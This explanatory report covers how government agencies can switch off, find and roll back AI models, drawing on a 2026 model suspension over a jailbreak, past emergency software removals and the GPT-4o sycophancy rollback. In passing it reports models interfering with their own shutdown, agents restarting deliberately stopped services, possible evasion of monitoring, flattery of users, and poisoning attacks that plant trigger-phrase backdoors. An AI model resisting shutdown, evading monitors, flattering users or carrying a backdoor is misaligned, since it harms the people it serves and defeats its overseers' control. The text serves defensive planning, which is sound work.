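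Anthropic replied the same evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), that the letter gave no specific details of the concern. The company described the jailbreak as narrow, essentially asking the model to read some software and fix the flaws. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, developers could hardly release new ones.

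Anthropic later tested other models on the examples in Amazon's report, and several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. In one example, Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the suspension did little to hinder attackers. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had read the report at Anthropic's request, also told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion.

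The government's case is better on timing than on evidence. Officials had a warning from a company that hosts the model and has invested heavily in its developer, and the model had been public for three days. Anthropic could have paused it for a weekend with fairly little disruption while it examined the report.

The order's legal basis was also disputed. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that the department had long held that using software remotely was not an export. A Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited covers military intelligence users from certain countries, while the order covered foreigners from every country.

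Customers complained mostly about lost security work. More than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the government asking it to lift the ban, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026). TechSpot reported that Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, lost access to systems it was evaluating.

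#### How the models came back

Two partial measures brought the models back. On 26 June the government let certain trusted partners, including their foreign employees, use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it stops more harmless coding requests than before. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8 and tells the user.

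The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic restored its own service the next day and promised to re-enable the cloud hosts as quickly as possible. Fable 5 had been off for almost three weeks. An approved list and a better filter would have caused much less disruption on the first evening, but the government and Anthropic needed two weeks to agree on the list, and the filter took time to train.

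#### Evidence for an agency

The suspension is strong evidence that a developer can stop a hosted model worldwide within hours, even when it disagrees with the decision. It isn't evidence that an agency could have done the same, because no agency shut the models off itself. Agencies that used the models lost them whether they wanted to or not. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reports that parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, lost Mythos 5, though the agency may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements. The order was meant to protect national security, but it disrupted work on securing the government's own networks.

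The case also shows little about keeping a service going, because Fable 5 was three days old and few public services can have depended on it. O'Brien and colleagues make the same point about two earlier withdrawals. Microsoft pulled its abusive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta pulled Galactica, a science model that made things up, after three days. They worry that companies will be less willing to pull a model that customers have built into many products. Keeping a service going would be much harder if the withdrawn model had drafted benefit decisions for two years.

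### Who should hold the switch?

The developer should be able to switch the model off because it can see misuse across all its customers. A benefits agency also needs a switch for its own use of the model, because it can see when it is refusing the wrong people, which the developer can't, and it knows how many claimants will go unpaid if the model stops. The agency's staff need to be able to use this switch at any time without asking a supplier.

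A central government office could have one switch that turns a model off at every agency. This would be useful if the model were compromised everywhere at once, since dozens of agencies would otherwise have to learn of the problem and act separately. But as the NSA's experience shows, a central office knows much less than each agency does about how that agency uses the model, and a total stop that is harmless in one place could stop ambulances in another. It seems better for the central office to order a stop and for agencies to carry it out, with a short deadline and a few exemptions that the office has approved in advance.

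Having several switches also protects against one of them failing. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bomber that broke up over North Carolina in 1961 and released two nuclear bombs. One bomb began its detonation process, and three of its four safety mechanisms were disengaged or useless. The last one, a simple low-voltage switch, prevented the explosion.

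If an agency has two switches that each fail one time in ten, and they fail independently, both will fail together one time in a hundred. But if staff need the same login system to reach the gateway and the network controls, a fault in that system disables both. Each extra switch is also another way for a working service to be turned off by mistake, by an attacker or by a supplier in a dispute. For most agencies, two switches of their own, controlled by different people, are probably enough, in addition to whatever the developer and the host can do.

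Whoever holds the switch, the model must not be able to control it. In tests, some models have interfered with their own shutdown. An agent might also restart a service that staff had deliberately stopped, simply because its job is to keep software running. An attacker who takes over an agent gains all of its permissions, and if those include changing the gateway's settings, the attacker can keep the agent switched on.

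No model should be able to use the account that controls the gateway or read its password. The software that watches for a trigger should run separately and shouldn't rely on the model's own reports of what it has done, since O'Brien and colleagues warn that advanced models may be able to evade monitoring. This separation is becoming harder to maintain because agencies now use models to write software, possibly including the gateway itself. A person who understands the code should approve any change to the part that stops a model, and then test that it still works.

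## Finding every copy: lessons from emergency software removals

An agency can disable a model with one working control point, but to remove it, the agency has to find every copy and every dependency, including those at contractors. That requires a complete list of where the model is. Suppose the benefits agency has switched off its claims model at the gateway. The same model may be part of the software that its call centre rents, or a contractor may use it to draft letters to claimants. There may be another copy on a forgotten test server. The staff who run the gateway can't see any of these.

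The best-documented removals involve ordinary software. The US Department of Homeland Security can order civilian agencies to act against a dangerous product, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) now issues these orders. The orders don't cover national security systems or certain military and intelligence systems. Orders from 2017, 2020 and 2024 dealt with different problems.

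### Kaspersky antivirus, 2017

Kaspersky Lab is a Moscow company that makes antivirus software, which can read almost every file on a computer. Homeland Security officials worried that Russian intelligence would exploit that access, with or without the company's consent. Two months after the order, the department's Jeanette Manfra said it had no conclusive evidence that the software had led to a breach (Fortune, 2017).

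CISA's *BOD 17-01*, which ordered agencies to remove Kaspersky products, took effect on 13 September 2017. Agencies had 30 days to search their systems and report which products they had found, on how many machines and how they had found them. By day 60 they had to submit a removal plan covering costs, any replacement and the security functions they would lose. They had to start removing the software on day 90 and report progress every 30 days until they finished.

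Manfra testified in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *A Survey of Compliance with the DHS Directive* (2018) that 94% of agencies had reported by mid-November, and that about 15% of those had found Kaspersky products. The agencies that had not reported were very small and lacked good scanning tools. NASA told the same hearing that it had found a few machines with the software since 2013, although it had no record of buying it. The software had probably come preinstalled with larger purchases, so a search of purchasing records would have missed it.

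GAO (2020) examined 12 agencies. Ten reported finding no Kaspersky products, one removed them before its plan was due, and the last finished on 6 December, a week before it was required to start. By April 2018 every civilian agency had attested that it was clear of the products. Homeland Security had not checked, although the order had promised "independent validation measures". GAO found that officials relied on the agencies' own reports because outside scans couldn't reach internal networks and there was no staff to check by hand.

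The order also left out Kaspersky code inside other companies' products. Congress closed that gap in December 2017 with a law banning anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", effective the following October. The law was much harder to obey. Officials quoted in The Daily Beast's *U.S. Government Can’t Get Controversial Kaspersky Lab Software Off Its Networks* said in May 2018 that the code was embedded in routers and firewalls, that removing it would take well over a year, and that Congress had provided no money for new devices. According to The Washington Times (2018), Homeland Security Secretary Kirstjen Nielsen said many suppliers hadn't known their own products contained it. The software also remained on some contractors' machines, according to Nextgov's *Kaspersky is Off All Federal Networks but Remains on Contractor Systems* (2018).

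Some of this alarm was probably excessive. The network company Juniper told The Daily Beast that Kaspersky code in its older products was off unless a customer turned it on. But in August 2019, the scanning company Expanse said it could still see Kaspersky software on government networks, according to Forbes' *Kaspersky Software Lingers On Sensitive Government Systems 2 Years After U.S. Ban*. Homeland Security replied that all agencies had confirmed by April 2018 that they had no Kaspersky software or had acted to remove it. Expanse had a commercial interest in finding more, but the department was relying on the same unchecked statements from agencies.

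### SolarWinds Orion, 2020

Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into SolarWinds and hid a backdoor in updates to Orion, the company's network-monitoring software. Customers could download these updates between March and June 2020, but the public didn't learn of the breach until December. Nearly 18,000 customers may have received a compromised update, and the attackers compromised nine federal agencies, according to GAO.

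CISA issued its order, *ED 21-01*, on Sunday 13 December. Agencies had to disconnect affected versions immediately, and each department's chief information officer had to confirm the disconnection by noon on Monday. The order named a malicious file to look for and gave its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents that identifies exact copies.

Agencies with the right skills had to copy the machine's memory before disconnecting it. Memory is lost when a computer loses power, so CISA later explained that, for agencies that could collect this evidence or were looking for someone who could, "disconnected" meant off the network but still running.

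Cleaning up took much longer. CISA initially required agencies to treat every machine that Orion had monitored as compromised and to replace every password Orion had used or stored. In January it relaxed these requirements for networks where investigators found no sign that the intruders had gone further. Agencies could rebuild Orion on those networks with a new version that the NSA had checked, but they had to label and isolate old backups so that nobody restored the backdoor by accident. Where the intruders had been active, agencies had until 16 July 2021 to finish removing them, 215 days after the first order.

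Of the 23 large civilian agencies whose reports GAO collected, 18 said they had done a forensic analysis, but six said they lacked enough log data to determine what the attackers had done. CISA did not close the order until January 2026 (Smith, 2026, *CISA Sunsets SolarWinds, Nine Other Emergency Directives*). It had concluded that agencies had completed the required work or that a standing directive now covered it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Closes Ten Emergency Directives After Federal Cyber Reviews*.

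### Ivanti remote-access devices, 2024

Ivanti Connect Secure lets staff log in to an office network remotely, and its companion product, Policy Secure, controls which devices may join the network. In January 2024, attackers were combining two flaws, one to skip the login and another to run their own commands. About 15 agencies used the products, according to Government Executive's *Agencies must disconnect all exposed Ivanti products by Friday, cyber officials say* (2024).

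At first, agencies could keep the devices running. CISA's *ED 24-01* (2024), issued on Friday 19 January, gave them until Monday night to install a temporary fix and then run a tool that checked for tampering. They had a week to send CISA a full inventory. But some attackers found ways around the fix and hid their traces from the tool. On 31 January, CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* gave agencies about two days to disconnect every device and until the following Monday to report.

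An agency could reconnect a device after resetting it to its factory state, rebuilding it with newer software and replacing the keys and passwords it had held. By 1 March agencies also had to reset the staff accounts linked to the devices. On 9 February CISA warned that a skilled intruder might keep access to a device even after a factory reset.

Each agency was responsible for checking systems that outside companies ran for it. FedRAMP (2024), the programme that approves cloud services for federal use, passed the order on to cloud providers. It asked for their reports on replaced keys and passwords by 1 pm on 5 February, 11 hours before the agencies' deadline.

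There appears to be no public audit of how well agencies complied, although CISA was due to report to senior officials by June. The effects on public services are poorly documented for all three orders. CISA was itself among the victims in 2024, when it took two of its systems offline and said there was no operational impact.

### Why the deadlines differed

| | Kaspersky | SolarWinds | Ivanti |
|---|---|---|---|
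| Problem | Suspected access by a foreign state | Backdoor in official updates | Flaws that attackers were using |
| First report on what agencies had | 30 days | Noon the next day | 7 days |
| Taking it off the network | Removal starts on day 90 | At once | 14 days after the first order, 2 days after the second |
| Last fixed deadline for cleaning up | None, but monthly reports | 215 days | 42 days |
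| Return to service | No | Yes, on conditions | Yes, after a rebuild |

The main reason for the difference is that attackers were already using the flaws in Orion and Ivanti's devices. With Kaspersky there was no known attack, and Homeland Security wanted to give the company a chance to respond, which it did on 10 November. Agencies also needed replacement antivirus software, because going without any could have made their computers less safe.

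The role of the product probably mattered too. If Orion is off, administrators can't monitor part of their network, but the services on it can keep running. Without a remote-access device, staff who work from home may not be able to work at all, which would explain why CISA tried a temporary fix first. In hindsight this looks like a mistake, because agencies could keep the devices connected for up to 14 days after the first order, during which some attackers found ways around the fix.

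The very short deadlines covered only disconnection. An agency that learns on Sunday that its AI model has been compromised could reasonably have to disable it by Monday, but nobody should expect it to find every copy by then. If the agency is withdrawing the model because of a dispute with the supplier, a deadline closer to the Kaspersky timetable makes more sense.

### Applying the same steps to an AI model

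The SolarWinds and Ivanti orders had roughly the same steps. Agencies identified the product, disconnected it, preserved evidence, rebuilt the system and certified the result. The Kaspersky order had no steps for evidence or rebuilding because there was no known intrusion to investigate. Disconnecting and certifying carry over fairly well to AI models, but AI models are much harder to identify.

Before searching, the agency has to decide what counts as the model. The Kaspersky order covered a brand, while the law covered any code the company had written. Many organisations adapt a model by training it further on their own data, and the adapted copy may have a different name. If the fault is in the model's weights, the adapted copies probably have it too, so the search should include them. If the only problem is that someone stole one agency's key, the search doesn't need to cover other copies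 of the model.

A file hash helped agencies find the SolarWinds backdoor, but hashes are less useful for finding models. Weights stored on an agency's own machine have a hash, but further training or compression changes the hash, so an adapted copy won't match. A model on a company's servers leaves no file at the agency, so staff have to look for network connections, API keys and invoices. If a supplier's product calls the model from the supplier's own servers, the agency may find none of these and has to ask the supplier.

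An agency can estimate how much it has missed by searching in two independent ways. Suppose a staff survey finds 30 applications that use the model, network logs show 24, and 18 are on both lists. The survey has therefore found 18 of the 24 in the logs, or three quarters. If it found the same share of all the applications, the total is

$$N \approx \frac{30 \times 24}{18} = 40$$

The two searches together have found 36, so about four are still missing. This is probably an underestimate, because applications that staff don't know about often leave no trace in the logs either. In particular, the estimate leaves out any models inside suppliers' products that neither search could find.

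Disconnecting a hosted model is easier than disconnecting antivirus software, because the developer can cut off copies that nobody has found. When Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5, customers lost access whether or not they had a list of where they used it. But an agency may first learn of a hidden dependency when something stops working. Cutting off a model this way also requires the developer's cooperation and doesn't work for copies on closed networks.

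The evidence also differs, because an agency usually can't copy the memory of a cloud company's server. The six agencies that lacked logs after SolarWinds still had access to the machines. Investigators will mostly want the model's exact version, its settings, the prompts and outputs, and a log of what the model did with its tools. Much of this may be on the supplier's machines, and suppliers delete it. Anthropic kept prompts and outputs from Fable 5 for 30 days, so an agency that noticed a fault after six weeks would have needed its own records.

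An agency can rebuild only part of an AI system as it would after an ordinary intrusion. It can reinstall the application around the model and replace every password the model could read, but it can't rebuild the model itself from a clean source, as it can with Orion.

The Kaspersky case suggests that a signed statement is not enough to certify removal. After the removal date, the agency can check its gateway logs and bills for further calls to the model. It can also ask each supplier which models its product now uses, a question that is harder to answer carelessly than whether one particular model is absent. For important systems, someone other than the signing official should check a sample.

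### What an inventory has to record

The Kaspersky order gave agencies 60 days to write down where the product was, what the affected machines were for, whom to contact and what might replace it. If an agency already has this information for its AI models, it can start removing one on the first day.

| Entry | Use during a removal |
|---|---|
| Model | Shows whether a warning concerns the agency |
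| Exact version | Separates faulty copies from sound ones |
| Host | Shows whom to call and how many routes to close |
| Application | Shows what will stop working |
| Data | Shows what the model could read or change |
| Owner | Gives a named person and a deputy to contact |
| Substitute | Shows what to use instead, whether a model or staff |

Knowing the exact version of a piece of software can prevent a lot of disruption. CISA's first SolarWinds order covered a broad range of Orion versions, and five days later CISA narrowed the list of versions that contained the backdoor. An agency that knew which version it had could tell whether it needed a full rebuild or only an upgrade.

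The public inventory of federal AI uses contains much less than this. OMB designed it to show what agencies use AI for, and doesn't ask them for an exact version or a substitute. Some entries are still helpful. The one for the VA's cybersecurity tool names the integrator, the model and the host, which is enough to know whom to call. But most entries give no details about the developer, the Treasury's entries left out Claude, and bulk reporting of commercial AI hides the products likely to contain a model.

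Agencies also compile the inventory only once a year, which is too slow. Fable 5 was suspended three days after its release, so no annual list could have included it. An agency needs an internal inventory that changes whenever an application does, preferably one that its gateway updates automatically. The agency shouldn't publish the full inventory, because a list of exact versions and the data they can reach would help an attacker.

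Even a perfect internal inventory covers only what the agency knows about. GSA could not have listed the unrequested chatbot in its building-maintenance software before discovering it. The Pentagon had a similar problem with its suppliers in 2026 and had to ask defence contractors to report their reliance on Claude.

### Component lists for AI

One remedy is for suppliers to list the components of their products in a software bill of materials. In 2014 Representative Ed Royce proposed requiring contractors to disclose every component of their software, but the bill did not become law, according to The Daily Beast. After the SolarWinds breach, an executive order of May 2021 made component lists part of federal software policy. In August 2025 CISA published a draft update of the minimum information these lists should contain.

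Two common formats for these lists now cover AI. CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, added AI models and datasets in 2024. Suppliers can use them to record a model's name, version and training data, and the earlier model it was adapted from. The last entry is especially useful for removal because it links a renamed, adapted copy to the faulty model. In 2025, cybersecurity agencies from the G7 countries set out a shared approach to component lists for AI.

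US agencies don't have to demand a component list from software suppliers. In January 2026 OMB withdrew a government-wide requirement for suppliers to attest that they follow secure development practices, and left each agency to decide what assurances it needs. An agency may ask for a component list in its contracts, but one that doesn't will probably discover its hidden models only when it has to remove them.

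Suppliers can only list what they know about, and in the Kaspersky case some didn't know what was in their products. With hosted AI, the contents can also change after purchase. A supplier can switch its product to another model overnight without sending the customer any new software, and some products choose between several models for each request, so a list from the day of purchase soon becomes unreliable. The supplier would have to list every model the product may call, report changes before they take effect, and record which model answered each request. With those records, the benefits agency could find out within minutes whether its call-centre software had used the faulty model, and on which calls.

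## Rollback, and what changes when a model has been compromised

Suppose the benefits agency has switched off its claims model and found every copy. It still receives 6,000 claims a day that the model used to draft. The quickest remedy is often to roll back to an earlier version. Staff already know that version's weaknesses, and the agency has tested and approved it.

Rollback works only under four conditions:

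- The earlier version still exists.
- The agency can pin its application to that version, meaning that it can fix the application to one exact version that won't change without the agency's consent.
- Data and settings that have changed since then still fit the earlier version.
- The earlier version doesn't have the same fault.

OpenAI more or less met these conditions when it reversed an update to ChatGPT in April 2025. The security company CrowdStrike had reversed a faulty update much faster in July 2024, but millions of computers stayed broken.

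### The update that made GPT-4o flatter people

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

OpenAI watched early use and user feedback for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model in every conversation, which quickly removed much of the harm. It started a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to keep the service stable. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users got the old version back first and that paying users were due to follow later on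 Tuesday.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update did well on the standard question sets, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of the release tests measured flattery. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the users' reactions. It later called this the wrong decision.

The cause was probably a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial separately. One of them rewarded the model in training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. Asking people in a trial whether they like the answers is also a poor way to detect a model that is too eager to please. A benefits agency could make the same mistake by asking caseworkers to rate drafts, because a model that always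 agreed with the caseworker's first impression would score well.

### The update that crashed 8.5 million computers

CrowdStrike's Falcon software watches computers for signs of an attack. On 19 July 2024 the company sent Windows machines a small file describing new attack techniques, and machines that loaded it crashed. CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and reversed it 78 minutes later, at 05:27, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024).

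By then the file had reached about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). Some staff at the FBI and the Justice Department couldn't sign in to their computers that morning, Gulf News reported. CrowdStrike's workaround required someone to repair each machine by hand, according to *Guidance for CrowdStrike Windows Outage* from CIS, a non-profit that helps state and local governments with security. *IT Disruptions from CrowdStrike's Update* (Cho, Humphreys and colleagues, 2024) notes that some users fixed the problem by restarting their machines several times.

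About 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon were online again by 29 July, ten days after the crashes, according to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024). The new file required Falcon to examine a 21st input, but Falcon supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when Falcon tried to read the missing one. In testing and in earlier releases, the rule for the 21st input had accepted any value, so Falcon had never needed to read it.

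The two rollbacks went differently mainly because of where the faulty version was. GPT-4o runs on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could restore the old version for every user without users doing anything. CrowdStrike's file was already on its customers' machines, and a machine that keeps crashing can't reliably download a correction. Reversing the file at the source protected only machines that hadn't yet received it.

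CrowdStrike's fault was also easier to notice, because crashed computers are obvious within minutes, whereas OpenAI needed days to conclude that its model was too agreeable. CrowdStrike could therefore stop its faulty update quickly, although restoring the computers took a long time. Most of OpenAI's delay came before it decided to act.

An agency that uses a hosted model can usually roll it back as OpenAI did, by changing the version in one place. An agency that runs copies on hundreds of laptops or field devices could have to repair them by hand, as many of CrowdStrike's customers did. It should update a few machines first, a practice CrowdStrike adopted after its outage, and make sure that the tool for installing versions still works when the model doesn't.

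### When the old version has gone

Developers retire old models, mostly to free computing capacity for new ones, as Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains. After the retirement date, requests to the model fail. The notice customers get varies a good deal between OpenAI, Anthropic, AWS (*Model lifecycle*), Microsoft and Google Cloud.

| Supplier | Notice before an old model ends | Other limits |
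|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months, or 3 for specialised variants; previews can get 2 weeks | Shorter if safety or legal compliance requires it |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Some cloud hosts set their own dates |
| AWS | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Access may lapse after 15 days without use |
| Microsoft's US government cloud | At least 60 days | Replacement arrives about 30 days before the end |
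| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | No new access in the last month |

Actual notice can be shorter than the general policy suggests. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 for software customers on 14 January 2027, three months later. On 23 November, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January, 60 days later. Models also don't last long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 and retired it a year later.

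An agency on a government cloud may have even fewer versions to return to. According to Microsoft, its government clouds usually offer one version of each model, and when a newer version arrives, customers can use both the old and the new for 30 days. In May 2026, its government schedule listed five OpenAI language models, with one version of each. If one of them had proved faulty, an agency could have switched to another model on the list, but it would have had to test that model on the agency's own work first.

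Thirty days is enough to catch a large fault but often too short to catch a small one. Suppose the benefits agency moves to a new version on the day it arrives, which raises the error rate from 1% to 1.5%. With a daily sample of 200 decisions and an alarm at seven errors, the agency needs about 30 working days, or six weeks, to notice, and by then the old version has been unavailable for nearly two weeks.

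An agency can lose the old version even sooner under AWS's 15-day rule. Once a model's notice period begins, a customer may lose access after 15 days without using it. An agency that upgrades and stops using the old version could therefore lose the ability to roll back within about two weeks, even if the retirement date is months away. AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* has the same rule for models launched before September 2026. Sending a small set of test claims through the old version every day would keep it in use and confirm that it still works.

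A supplier can make exceptions when it retires a model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, restored it after some paying users objected, and later announced that it would permanently remove the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI and AWS mention private arrangements for keeping a retired model, while Microsoft states that its retirement dates can't be extended. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its old models for the long term, but an agency can use a preserved model only if someone runs it.

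Retirement improves safety by stopping customers from relying for years on models with known weaknesses. Microsoft also reserves the right to retire a model on shortened notice if it has security problems, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* promises "as much notice as reasonably possible" in such a case. The agency would then lose the version at the same time as it learned of the fault.

### Keeping a copy

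An agency can avoid these schedules by running an open-weight model, one whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. The agency can then keep every version it has used. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. The agency also has to keep the software and settings it used with each version, and enough suitable machines to run the model.

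Self-hosting moves a lot of work to the agency. The developer may publish a warning about a fault, but it can't withdraw or repair copies that others have downloaded. An agency without staff who follow these warnings could keep a dangerous version for years because nobody forces it to upgrade. The agency would also have to find every archived copy if it later had to remove the model completely, so it should keep only a few labelled versions in one place.

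A benefits agency with a small technical staff will probably find a hosted model with a tested earlier version easier to manage. Self-hosting makes more sense if it would be very damaging for a supplier to cut off access, or if the agency already has a team that runs its own models.

### Pinning, and what a pin leaves out

The earlier version may still exist but be hard to select, because some model names are aliases that always point to the newest version. On Google Cloud, an alias switches automatically when a new stable version comes out, so an application that uses one can start getting different answers although nobody has changed its code. To pin a version, the agency has to use its exact name.

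Microsoft lets many customers choose whether an application moves to each new default version, moves only when its current version retires, or never moves automatically. If the agency chooses the last option, the application stops working on the retirement date.

If a model drafts benefit refusals, it is arguably safer for it to stop working than to change untested, because staff will notice that it has stopped. For a tool that summarises meetings, an automatic upgrade does little harm and saves work. Pinning a model version also has a drawback, because an agency that delays every upgrade until the old version is retired has to handle many changes at once.

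Pinning a software version may not block every update. CrowdStrike's customers could keep Falcon one or two versions behind the latest release, but this setting didn't apply to the file that crashed their machines. The company has since let customers choose when and where they receive such files.

A supplier can change a model's safety filter or system prompt while the version name stays the same. Claude Fable 5 returned from its suspension in July 2026 with a filter that blocked more harmless coding requests than before, so even an agency that had pinned the model would have seen a change. Integrators can also change their own instructions to the model, so the agency should ask them to record and announce those changes.

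### Old version, new settings

The agency will have changed other things between an upgrade and a rollback. Staff may have rewritten the instructions for drafting refusals to suit the new version, or added a field to the claims form. Nobody has tested the old version with the new instructions.

Sometimes the old model won't run at all. For example, Anthropic removed temperature, a setting customers could adjust to control how much a model's answers vary, from the version of its connection software dated 21 October 2026, for every model. If an agency adopts that version along with a new model and later restores the old model with its old temperature setting, every request will return an error until someone removes the setting or restores the old connection version as well.

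Search tools can cause a similar problem. Many applications use a separate model to turn documents into lists of numbers, so that software can find the passages closest in meaning to a question. An index built with one such model won't work with another, so the agency may have to process the whole rulebook again if it replaces that model.

The agency should save everything that belongs to a version together, including its instructions, settings, connection version and search index. To roll back, it should restore them as a set and then run its test claims. But if, for example, the rules on housing costs changed last week, last month's rulebook is wrong, and staff have to add the change to the old set before they use it.

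### Checking that the old version is sound

Errors that appear after an update may have another cause, though people tend to blame the update. If employers introduced a new payslip format in the same week, the previous version may misread it too. The agency can find out by running the problem cases through the previous version before returning that version to live work.

If a version misreads a proportion $p$ of payslips, the chance that it reads $n$ of them without a mistake is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

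$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If staff run 300 claims with the new payslips through the old version and find no misreadings, they can be about 95% confident that it misreads fewer than 1% of such claims. A caseworker can recheck 20 decisions a day, so 15 caseworkers could check all 300 in one day. Staff should also test ordinary claims, because the update may have fixed other faults that the old version still has.

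An older model may have the same fault as the one it replaces. In the dispute over Claude Fable 5, Anthropic found that older and weaker models could also produce the exploit that had worried officials. If that is right, returning to an older Claude wouldn't have removed the weakness.

Even in OpenAI's case, the versions differed only in degree. The company had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for some time before the April update, and it described the restored version only as more balanced.

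Versions of a model also tend to share the same initial training. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, and each involved further training of a model that had already learned from a huge collection of text. Rolling back can undo the latest round of training, but it doesn't remove a fault that came from the original text. This limitation matters most when someone put the fault there on purpose.

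### What an attacker can change

A compromise can affect several parts of an AI system, and rollback helps with only some of them. If someone has altered the weights file on the agency's servers, restoring an untouched earlier copy solves the problem. Rollback doesn't help against a stolen key, which works with any version of the model, or a forged rulebook, which every version will follow.

Attackers can also tamper with a model before the agency receives it. Developers collect much of their training text from public websites, so an attacker can try to poison a model by planting documents there. A poisoned model may have a backdoor, which means it seems normal except when a hidden trigger phrase makes it behave badly.

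| What the attacker changed | Does an earlier version help? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | No | Cancel the key and issue a new one |
| Rulebook or stored notes | No | Restore them from before the change |
| Weights on the agency's machine | Yes, if that copy is untouched | Load a verified copy |
| Examples the agency used for further training | Yes, if the version is older than that training | Remove the bad examples and retrain |
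| The developer's original training text | Only if that version never learned from the bad documents | Use another model or staff |

### How few documents it takes

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share of the training text. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control some percentage of that text, which would have made large models hard to poison because they learn from so much of it.

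The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 such documents in the training text, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

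Souly and colleagues also taught a partly trained model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German after a trigger. In another experiment, they further trained an existing chatbot to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. In both cases, the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. When they continued training the German-switching model on clean text alone, the backdoor weakened only slowly.

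These experiments don't prove that 250 web pages could corrupt the model behind a government service. The largest model in the study is probably much smaller than the ones agencies buy, and producing gibberish is a simple behaviour. Making a model approve certain claims while it handles all others correctly could be harder. The attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

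The result on further training is more worrying for an agency that adapts a model to its own records, because one dishonest employee or contractor could add a few hundred bad examples. The agency can reduce this risk by restricting who may add training examples and recording who added each one.

### Why nobody may know the last good version

A hidden trigger is hard to find by testing. If the trigger appears in one claim in a million, a test with 10,000 ordinary claims has about a 1% chance of including it. If the attacker invented the phrase, the chance is practically zero. Souly and colleagues note that typical tests can miss backdoors for this reason. The models they had trained to switch to German when they saw a trigger mostly ignored phrases that only resembled it.

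Investigators do better when they can examine a model's weights and training data. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with this access succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, did not. This was one exercise, and it tested for a concealed goal rather than a trigger phrase. But an agency that rents a model is in much the same position as the fourth team.

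Microsoft researchers have since developed a scanner for hidden triggers, described in *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026). It needs the model's files, so an agency could use it on an open-weight model but not on a rented one. The scanner works best on triggers that produce a fixed response, so a clean result doesn't rule out a subtler backdoor.

Investigators have more evidence to work with when ordinary software is compromised than when a model is. After the SolarWinds breach, they could identify the updates that contained the backdoor and tell agencies which versions to avoid. A poisoned document may have been on the web for years, and every version of a model since then may have been trained on it.

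An agency may not know when a model was tampered with, even if the tampering happened at the agency. If its logs go back 90 days and the intruder is already active in the oldest entry, the agency cannot tell which earlier backups are clean.

An attack leaves traces when someone uses it, because the trigger has to appear in the request. If the agency has kept the full text of its claims, investigators can search the suspicious approvals for an odd phrase they share.

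### Responding in the right order

US agencies generally use guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to respond to computer intrusions. The current edition, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2025), covers containing an incident, preserving evidence, removing the cause and checking backups before restoring them. NIST wrote it for computer systems in general, but it also works for AI with a few additions.

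The first step is containment, which at the benefits agency means disabling the model, cancelling its permission to change records and holding any drafts that caseworkers haven't signed. If the agency runs the model itself, staff should disconnect its machine from the network but leave it powered on, as CISA advised after the SolarWinds breach.

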